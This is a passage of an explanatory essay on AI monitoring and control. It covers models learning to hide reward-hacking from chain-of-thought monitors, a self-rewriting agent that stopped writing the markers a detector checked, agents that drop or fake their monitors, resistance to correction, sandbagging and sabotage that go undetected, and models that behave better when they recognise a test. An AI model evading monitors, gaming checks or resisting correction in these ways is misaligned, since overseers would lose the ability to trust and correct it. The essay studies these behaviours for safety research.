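- On Lean4, the model had to translate a theorem into a formal language. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a theorem stating that true is true would pass.

The monitor was a language model of similar size that read the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer. The researchers compared training on the task reward alone with training that also rewarded the model for avoiding flags. In a third version, they added a reward for informative reasoning. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

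| Task and reward | Answers that cheated | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 96% | 92% |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 72% | 28% |
| MBPP, with informative reasoning | 12% | 89% |
| BigMath, task only | 99% | 32% |
| BigMath, task and monitor | 97% | 6% |
| BigMath, with informative reasoning | 1% | 94% |
| Lean4, task only | 85% | 16% |
| Lean4, task and monitor | 98% | 1% |
| Lean4, with informative reasoning | 26% | 51% |

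On MBPP, the model cheated openly until the monitor was added to the reward, much like the agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment. On the other two tasks, the monitor was already failing under the task reward alone. The model cheated on nearly every BigMath answer, so the monitor's 32% accuracy means it caught about a third of the cheating. Adding the monitor to the reward then removed most of that remaining accuracy. On Lean4, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 15% of the time, and the real one did barely better.

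When Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean4 experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B, cheating rose from 6% to 83% of answers under the task reward, and the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%. These figures don't prove that training damaged the monitor, because accuracy would also have fallen if the monitor had never been able to detect this kind of cheating and the cheating had become common. They support their interpretation with the transcripts, in which the model works through genuine steps and then gives an answer that exploits the loophole. The reasoning stayed almost perfectly legible on all three tasks, so a person skimming it would have noticed nothing wrong.

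### A reward for informative reasoning

The information-theory paper also works out what a monitor needs from the text. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, and *Y* the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has the prompt. If δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning, then

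0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

For example, with *I* = 0.02, reading the reasoning can add at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the reasoning contains no information about cheating, reading it adds nothing, even for a perfect reader.

Developers can't compute this for misconduct they haven't thought of, so Anwar and colleagues instead reward information about the whole output. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts. The reward for an attempt with reasoning *z* and output *o* is

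ln *p*(*o* | *z*) − ln [average of *p*(*o* | *z*′) over the reasoning *z*′ of all the attempts],

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the billing agent makes four attempts and edits a test in one of them. Given its own reasoning, that edit had a probability of 0.9, and given the reasoning from each of the other attempts, it would have had a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.3, so before the division the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. If the reasoning in all four attempts had been equally uninformative about the edit, the reward would be ln 1 = 0.

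As the table shows, adding this reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on two tasks and partly preserved it on Lean4, even though the reward still included the monitor. But accuracy overstates how well the monitor worked, because the model also cheated much less, and a monitor that never flags anything is right whenever the model doesn't cheat. On Lean4, such a monitor would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the real one. The fall in cheating and the fuller reasoning are clearer gains.

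In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues took an MBPP model that had learned to hide its cheating and trained it further. They used a version of this reward that also limits how far the model's outputs can change for a given chain of thought. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37%, and false alarms stayed below 4%. The model cheated in 27% of its answers instead of 86%. On the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in text.

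Supporters of the strict rule could object that this is still training on the reasoning. The researchers reply that the reward doesn't involve any monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade. But the reward still gives the model a reason to invent a private code, because the estimate uses the model's own ability to interpret its reasoning. In another experiment, a small model had to solve equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. In one of five runs with the information reward, its reasoning became unreadable to the monitor. This run had by far the highest information score, although the model mostly failed to solve the equations.

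*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes another remedy that does not use a monitor's verdict. A language model compares outputs that earned different rewards on the same query and describes what the reward seems to favour. The developer then uses these descriptions to train the model to discuss the reward in its reasoning.

### OpenAI's measurements over longer training

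In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating.

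OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, however rare cheating is, so g-mean² avoids the problem that accuracy has on Lean4.

OpenAI applied the evaluations at successive points in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI called these runs only two data points and warned that much longer training could still harm monitorability. It also found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

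The early rise may not be a general effect of reinforcement learning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the rise depended strongly on the training data, especially on its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Better reasoning performance did not imply more transparent reasoning. The gains came mainly from more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, not from the answer depending more on the reasoning.

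### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even in tests that did not encourage evasion (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty.

A monitor can get much worse this way even if it catches the same share of violations in each kind of text as before. Suppose it catches 90% of violations when the agent's reasoning is long and 40% when the reasoning is short. If the share of violations with short reasoning rises from 10% to 60%, the overall catch rate falls from 85% to 60%.

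In tests of destructive actions, and of whether a patient's opinion sways a medical answer, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when its reasoning was equally long, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. In the medical tests, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on what looked like independent grounds. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw only actions did better, partly because Astra hid some of its violations more clumsily.

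Astra can also control its reasoning far better than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 61% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read its reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra about the monitor. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks came with none. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

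OpenAI points out that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests that instruct the model to evade, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) objects that part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading Astra's reasoning. For example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. This could be because Astra misbehaved less or because the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour.

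The cause of the decline is unsettled. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and is still investigating. It found that control over reasoning increased along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to greater capability but argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. It notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning. It also suggests that Astra's pretraining text may have contained many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

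Astra's architecture is another possible cause of the increase in control. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can compute more before writing anything down. OpenAI is confident that the architecture isn't the cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

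### Why the results differ

The results of OpenAI's 2025 study and the loophole experiments can both be true of one training run. OpenAI averaged over many environments, while Anwar and colleagues tested the monitor on the same cheating that the reward encouraged. If a monitor's score fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in one of 24 environments and stayed the same in the rest, the average would fall by only 0.025.

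It also seems to matter whether the misconduct requires written reasoning. A model can put a minus sign in front of any number without written reasoning, so the BigMath reward gave it no incentive to keep the plan in the text. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that did require written reasoning, a monitor that saw the reasoning and the actions detected the work every time. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that a plotter can keep useful notes on train times without writing down the plot. An agent might likewise write down the steps it needs but not their purpose.

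Optimization can weaken a monitor that is never trained against, but it doesn't always. Ordinary training can leave the monitor nearly useless when the reward has a loophole that takes little thought to exploit, and penalties on answers or length can make the reasoning less informative. Two large runs had no measurable loss in monitorability. Astra's did decline, so the problem can't be ruled out for a leading model, although that decline may have begun before reinforcement learning.

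### What repeated measurement would settle

A developer could save copies of a model throughout training and run the same tests on each to learn when monitorability starts to decline. If it is already low when reinforcement learning starts, the likely causes are the architecture and the pretraining data. If it falls steadily afterwards, the developer should look at the rewards. Comparing chains of thought of equal length from each copy would show whether the model is writing less or leaving more out.

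Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. The developer could continue training several copies of the same saved model, removing the reward for brevity from some and repairing known loopholes for others. Each version would need more than one run. When OpenAI trained models of different sizes once each, one clearly did not fit the pattern of the others, perhaps by chance.

The tests also need enough misconduct to detect, and better-aligned models misbehave less. OpenAI discards some results when a test yields fewer than three positive cases. A capable model may also distort the measurement. On coding tasks, the monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when it asked Astra to be more monitorable.

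OpenAI says it will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. A limit on the average score would miss a monitor that failed on only one kind of misconduct, so each kind would need its own limit.

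## Which protections survive when the agent rewrites itself?

Training changes an agent's weights, but people usually write the code around the model, including its instructions, its tools and any monitor that runs alongside them. Some agents now edit this code themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that changes its own tools while it works on a problem. If the billing agent could edit its own code this way, it might also improve, break or delete its monitor.

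### A heuristic that took credit for discoveries

The problem is older than language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980, looked for new ideas in areas such as number theory, chip design and a war game about space fleets. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for proposing and judging ideas, and could apply them to one another to create new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been.

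EURISKO is best known in AI safety for heuristics that cheated its scoring system. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare some of them to viruses in an Alignment Forum article. Lenat (1983) confirms the main story in *EURISKO*. One of the first heuristics that the program created, H59, quickly reached a score of 999. Lenat couldn't see why it scored so high until he watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

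Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

H59 claimed false credit without rewriting the scoring system, so a lock on the scoring code would not have stopped it unless the locked code also decided which heuristics deserved credit. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat's papers carefully avoided technical details of this kind, and he kept the code private. The code has since turned up in public archives, so somebody could now check whether it made that decision. Lenat's own review was another safeguard. While EURISKO worked on the war game, he reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics he thought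 were invalid.

### An agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues use tests instead.

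The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its test runs and writes an improvement to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model inside the agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of programming tasks, up from 20%.

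When its context grew long, the model sometimes typed out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false tool calls and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools every time the system called the model. A perfect average was 2.

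Over 150 rounds, the system produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting false tool calls from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, because its code no longer wrote the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The underlying problem remained. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so a hurried reviewer might have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

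The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents during self-modification because agents cheated more often when they could see it. Agent 114 may therefore not have planned to defeat the detector. A system that tries many changes and favours high scores can keep a change that defeats the detector even if the agent made it for another reason.

Zhang and colleagues noticed the cheating because the archive keeps a record of every change. They had also run the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits. For future systems, they suggest exploring a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, much like Lenat's protected code. But the detector's code was intact when agent 114 got its perfect score, so to catch this agent, the protected part would also have to record the tool calls itself. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, says that more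 work is needed to prevent such attempts.

The agents also had no control over the process for choosing which of them to keep and copy. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to be able to modify it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, already let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Protecting the outer layer is therefore a choice, and developers can drop that protection when they want faster improvement.

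### Three ways to judge a rewrite

An agent that plans can predict the effects of a rewrite and decide whether it wants them. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

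In their model, each action includes a choice about what the agent will be like at the next step. The agent can change its policy or its utility function, which scores what happens at each step between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts it as though its present policy will keep making the choices.
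- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the rewritten version will make the choices.

Suppose the billing agent has ten bugs left to fix and expects to fix six of them, earning 1 point for each (the numbers are invented). It considers replacing its goal with one that counts every outcome as a success. It also considers deleting a search tool, which would halve the number of bugs it fixes. The table gives the value each kind of agent would assign to each option.

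| Rewrite | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New goal that counts everything as success | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Deletion of the search tool | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The hedonistic agent adopts the new goal and then has no reason to fix anything. No other goal could be worth more to it, because the score for each step can't exceed 1. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep receiving its scores, and people may find the agent hard to stop.

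The ignorant agent rates all three options equally, so it may damage itself by accident. EURISKO nearly did something similar because one of its heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should delete them. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first it chose to delete. Lenat also reports that the program's attempts to modify its own control code always led to bugs.

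Only the realistic agent makes safe changes. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that every later version of it will choose actions as good as those the original version would have chosen, judged by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only when it expected a strict gain. The 2016 proof doesn't need that condition, so the result still holds if the agent chooses at random between equally good rewrites.

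"Safe" here means safe for the original goal, which may be wrong. A realistic agent will resist people who try to correct a mistaken goal, and it may turn itself into a version that has stopped learning or exploring. As with current-reward-function optimization, the agent can still falsify the inputs to its utility function. The agent in the model also knows what each rewrite will do, but real agents often learn this only by testing the new version.

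### A monitor inside or outside the goal

Everitt and colleagues' result applies directly to monitors, although they don't discuss them. Suppose the monitor slows the billing agent slightly, so the agent expects to fix 6 bugs with the monitor and 6.1 without it. If its goal counts only fixed bugs, a realistic agent will leave the monitor out of its next version while keeping the goal unchanged. Hibbard's condition would save the monitor only if removing it brought no gain.

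An agent that is indifferent to its monitor may still drop it in a rewrite, as Yudkowsky warned. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping a component the agent doesn't care about, the monitor has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving 50 rewrites. This risk applies only when the monitor is part of the code the agent rewrites. If the monitor runs on another machine, the agent can rewrite itself completely without affecting the monitor's code.

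An agent has a reason to keep its monitor if its goal rewards having one, as with the bonus described earlier. With a bonus of 1 point for a working monitor, keeping the monitor is worth 7 points and dropping it 6.1, so the agent copies it into each new version.

However, the agent protects the monitor only as its current goal defines it. If "working" means that a program called the monitor returns a verdict on every run, the agent can replace it with one that instantly approves everything. The agent then earns 6.1 + 1 = 7.1 points, more than it would by keeping the real monitor. Agent 114 got its perfect score through a similar gap between what the researchers measured and what they wanted.

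If the developers notice the mistake, a realistic agent has a reason to stop them from correcting the definition. The developers would have to define the monitor correctly at the start or give the agent a goal that includes accepting corrections. The difficulties with corrigibility described earlier then apply to every version of the agent.

### Parts with different aims

An agent can be reflectively stable, meaning that it would choose to keep its present design if it could change it, even if its parts have different aims. So an agent able to rewrite itself might leave alone a monitor trained only to be accurate, though it might also want to retrain the monitor to serve its own goal. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes says he would enjoy having access to AlphaZero, a chess program whose only goal is to win, and wouldn't want to change its goal to match his own. He also says that if he could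 rewrite his brain, he would not train his senses on the same reward as his decisions, because he wants an accurate picture of the world.

Byrnes limits this argument. If AlphaZero were a powerful agent pursuing its own goals, he would want those goals to match his. He also has some complaints about his brainstem, which can stop him from crossing a safe footbridge. Parts with different aims may therefore start to trick or hack one another.

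The comparison with the senses also leaves out that a monitor, unlike a person's eyesight, usually informs a reviewer who may stop the agent. Suppose the billing agent fixes 6 bugs without a monitor. The monitor's check for faulty repairs raises that number to 7, but its reports to a reviewer cause delays that lower it to 6.5. A realistic agent whose goal counts only repairs will therefore keep the check and delete the reports.

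If the developers could make the checking and reporting functions inseparable, the agent would keep both, because 6.5 with both is more than 6 with neither. That is hard to do when the agent can edit the code that connects them. The reporting function might be safer on an outside machine that also performs the check, so that the agent can't get the check's useful result without the report.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

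An agent that wants to keep its monitor through many rewrites has to trust each new version to want the same. Agents that rely on mathematical proof for this trust run into the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. Let "safe" mean that the monitor keeps working. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because the successor will think of plans that the agent would not. It therefore needs a general argument:

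1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can check step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove step 2 in *T*. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then *T* also proves *S*. An agent that could prove step 2 for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including deleting the monitor.

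The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier result that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

- Suppose *T* does not prove *S*. Adding "*S* is false" to *T* then produces a consistent system, *U*.
- Suppose *T* does prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true". Since *S* is false in *U*, it follows in *U* that *T* does not prove *S*.
- But "*T* does not prove *S*" means the same as "*U* is consistent". *U* has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

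The two assumptions can't both be true, so if *T* proves the conditional statement, it must also prove *S*.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system. The systems form a sequence that starts with *T*₀. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ is built from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉, but that successor can trust only one that uses *T*₈. After ten rewrites, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't trust any further successor by this method. Other constructions avoid this decline but can lead to endless procrastination, in which each version puts off an essential task because it trusts the next version to do it.

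Researchers have made more progress on how a system can trust its own later beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Roughly, if the algorithm learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it should already assign a probability of about 90% or more. It can therefore trust its later beliefs without assuming that they are always true. But it doesn't choose actions, and it needs far too much computation for practical use. Extending this trust to agents that plan and build successors remains an open problem.

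Today's agents don't need proofs to rewrite themselves, so the obstacle doesn't stop them. But it makes it hard for an agent that wants to keep its monitor to guarantee that its successors will keep it too. The agent can check that the next version contains an exact copy of the monitor, but this doesn't prove that the next version will keep it.

Developers can test each version instead. If a new version completes 300 independent trial runs without touching its monitor, developers can be about 95% confident that it would touch the monitor in fewer than 1% of similar runs. But the trials don't cover unfamiliar situations, and developers have to repeat them after every rewrite that might affect the agent's motives.

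### How the protections compare

Isolation survives changes to the agent's code best, because permissions don't depend on the agent's goals. It also doesn't require the agent to prove anything about its successor. But a rewrite can change the information that reaches the monitor, as agent 114's rewrite did. In that experiment, the isolated environment could have kept its own list of commands for the researchers to compare with the model's claims.

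Changes to the model are harder for an isolated monitor to handle. Zhang and colleagues hope that future agents will rewrite their own training scripts and update their underlying models. Like ordinary training, such an update could break a probe, but it could not break a program that compares test files with the original copies.

Indifference works well alongside isolation. An indifferent agent has no reason to attack the barrier around the monitor, and the barrier protects the monitor from accidental deletion. But the indifference can disappear in a rewrite. The version of current-reward-function optimization that lets users correct the agent is ignorant in the sense defined above. The agent accepts corrections because it ignores how changes to its goal will affect its later behaviour, so it also won't avoid a rewrite that makes its successor hostile to the monitor.

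Endorsement is the only one of these protections that gives the agent a reason to carry the monitor into its next version and to repair it if it breaks. It would matter most if the agent also rebuilt the machines and permissions on which isolation depends. But it has the least evidence behind it, and it depends on the agent correctly understanding what the monitor is for and on each successor sharing that understanding.

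### Testing what agents keep

Researchers could compare these protections in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. They would give the starting agent a small monitor and a useless component of the same size that uses as much compute. At first, neither component would affect which agents the system copied. After 50 rewrites, the researchers would plant known violations to see which lines of descent still had a working monitor, and count how many still had the useless component.

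If the monitor and the useless component disappeared equally often, the agents were probably indifferent to the monitor. If the monitor disappeared more often, something in the agents' goals or behaviour was working against it. Other runs could include instructions explaining why people need the monitor. If those agents kept the monitor more often than the useless component, the instructions gave them some reason to preserve it. The researchers could then offer a better monitor to find out whether the agents valued oversight or only the original program.

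The researchers would also need runs in which the monitor lowered an agent's score. An agent might follow instructions to keep a monitor that didn't hurt its score, but lose it once the system favoured faster descendants. To test isolation, they could move the monitor and the record of tool calls outside the agent's code and count how many violations the monitor still missed.

Such a comparison would need many runs, and a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming tasks took about two weeks. But the experiment on false tool calls tested each agent on only three tasks, so a smaller comparison should be feasible. The comparison would cover only the kinds of rewrites current agents can make, and a more capable agent might find changes that leave the monitor working in every test but disable it later.

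## Can endorsement be established before the agent can defeat the monitor?

An agent that endorsed its monitor would keep it through every rewrite, but developers would first have to establish that it did. They can watch what the agent does, read its reasoning and probe its activations. These are all forms of monitoring, and an agent that doesn't endorse its monitor may mislead the developers who use them. Developers can therefore trust evidence of endorsement only as far as their monitoring would work on an agent that lacked it. Isolating the monitor avoids this circularity because an engineer can check a machine's permissions without relying on the agent's honesty.

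Suppose the billing company begins by thinking its agent is as likely to support its monitor as not (the numbers are invented). A supportive agent never interferes with the monitor. An unsupportive one interferes in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises a fraction *a* of them, the chance that the agent is supportive after 100 tests without interference is

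1 / [1 + (1 − 0.05(1 − *a*))¹⁰⁰].

This is 99.4% if an unsupportive agent would recognise none of the tests, 62% if it would recognise nine in ten, and 50% if it would recognise them all, in which case the company has learned nothing.

### Byrnes's Fraught Valley

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes treats the problem as one of timing. Early in training, on what he calls the Path of Incompetence, the planning part of an agent is too limited to undermine the parts that oversee it. Later, developers hope to reach the Trail of Corrigibility, where the agent understands how it is built and endorses the design. An agent that can defeat its monitor but does not yet endorse it is in what he calls the Fraught Valley.

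Suppose the billing agent becomes able to defeat its monitor after 600 hours of training and comes to endorse it after 900. The valley lasts 300 hours. Byrnes would shorten it at both ends. Hardening the monitor might keep the agent from defeating it until hour 700, and installing the right motives earlier might bring endorsement forward to hour 650. The agent would then endorse the monitor before becoming able to defeat it, and there would be no valley.

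Byrnes thinks hardening the monitor only delays its defeat. To install motives before then, he suggests controlling the order in which the agent learns, so that it picks up ideas relevant to correction early and becomes self-aware late. Developers might even build parts of the agent's world model by hand. But they can't install these motives at the very start, because an agent can't care about people's ability to correct it until it has some concept of people.

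Language models get such concepts from the text they read before reinforcement learning begins, which should help, but they seem to learn about tests at the same time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. Even the base version, which had only learned to predict text, represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones. If that difference reflects an understanding of tests, it may already be too late to teach a language model about correction first.

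Developers can estimate when a model becomes able to defeat its monitor by telling it to attack the monitor and counting its successes. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes sabotage a task undetected. So a current model can already defeat its monitor for some kinds of misconduct. Developers can't use a similar instruction to find out when a model endorses its monitor, because a model told to show support can fake it.

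### Behaviour when the agent thinks nobody is watching

If the billing agent believes its monitor is off and still doesn't tamper with the tests, it probably has some reason other than avoiding a flag. But the company has to convince the agent that the monitor is off, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which records came from tests. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. The choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose separate questions for each model. Their results measure what a model can work out when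 asked, which may be more than it considers while doing a task.

Developers often measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in six open models. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of the answers showed no sign of awareness. The probe's score barely predicted which answers would show it. The probe may have responded partly to the style of the prompts, so its score isn't a direct measure of awareness either.

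*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk in which Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. A model may therefore behave better in a test it recognises than it does elsewhere.

By 2026, models' awareness of being evaluated had made some outside assessments nearly uninformative. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before its release. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's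 Shortform*. The news site Transformer adds that Astra may recognise evaluations more often than it mentions them, because it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network. But some models from other companies have wrongly described real environments as simulated before causing security incidents, so an agent's stated belief that it is in a simulation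 is a poor excuse for an attack.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by basing the simulation, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, on real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off partway, and had a new model continue it while another language model simulated the tools. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A judge asked to pick the real continuation chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

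This is better evidence than a contrived test, because the tasks were real and Astra rarely said it had noticed anything. But the earlier objection still applies, because the monitor may have caught less of Astra's misconduct.

### Reports of faults in the monitor

An agent's response to a broken monitor can show whether it endorses the monitor or is merely indifferent to it, because only an agent that endorses the monitor has a reason of its own to report the fault.

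OpenAI ran a test that comes close to this. In it, a reviewer model had just refused one of the agent's commands, and in some cases a poor configuration let the agent bypass the reviewer. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and exploited the poor configuration in 0.3%. Astra did neither. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on it. But OpenAI scored only whether the agent respected the refusal, so an indifferent agent could also get a perfect score.

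In another test, OpenAI gave the models questions that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to admit the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra. Astra's honesty about its tools is encouraging, but unlike a missing search tool, a broken monitor may not affect the answer the user wants. An agent could therefore finish a task well without mentioning the fault.

Developers could test for endorsement more directly by breaking the monitor in some runs and an unimportant component in others. If the billing agent reports 60% of faults in its monitor and 20% of faults in a program that counts log lines, it seems to care more about the monitor than about tidiness. If it reports both at the same rate, it may just be conscientious about faults in general.

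A deceptive agent could also pass this test, since it would lose little by reporting a planted fault and would gain trust. The test is harder to fake when the fault gives the agent something it wants, such as a way to finish a task that the monitor had blocked. Even then, an agent might report small faults while it waits for a more useful one. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges a similar gap in its own work. It found no instances of three Claude models sabotaging research, but says sophisticated models might do so only when they are confident of success.

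### What developers claim from internal signs

Interpretability tools read a network's activations, so they might reveal a motive that the agent keeps out of its words and actions. Anthropic has made such tools part of its safety assessments. For Opus 4.6, it experimented with several, including sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that researchers can try to interpret.

Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. The model also doesn't always say when it has recognised a test. If the analyses are right, the tools detected an awareness that matters to an overseer, and the results show why a model's understanding of a rule is poor evidence that it supports the rule.

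Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Monitoring of internal use detected attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and detected no evasion of oversight. These are claims about conduct, and the monitoring results depend on the monitors noticing evasion. Opus 5's responses often include the caveat that it can't introspect reliably, which is a reason not to rely on its own account of whether it endorses being monitored.

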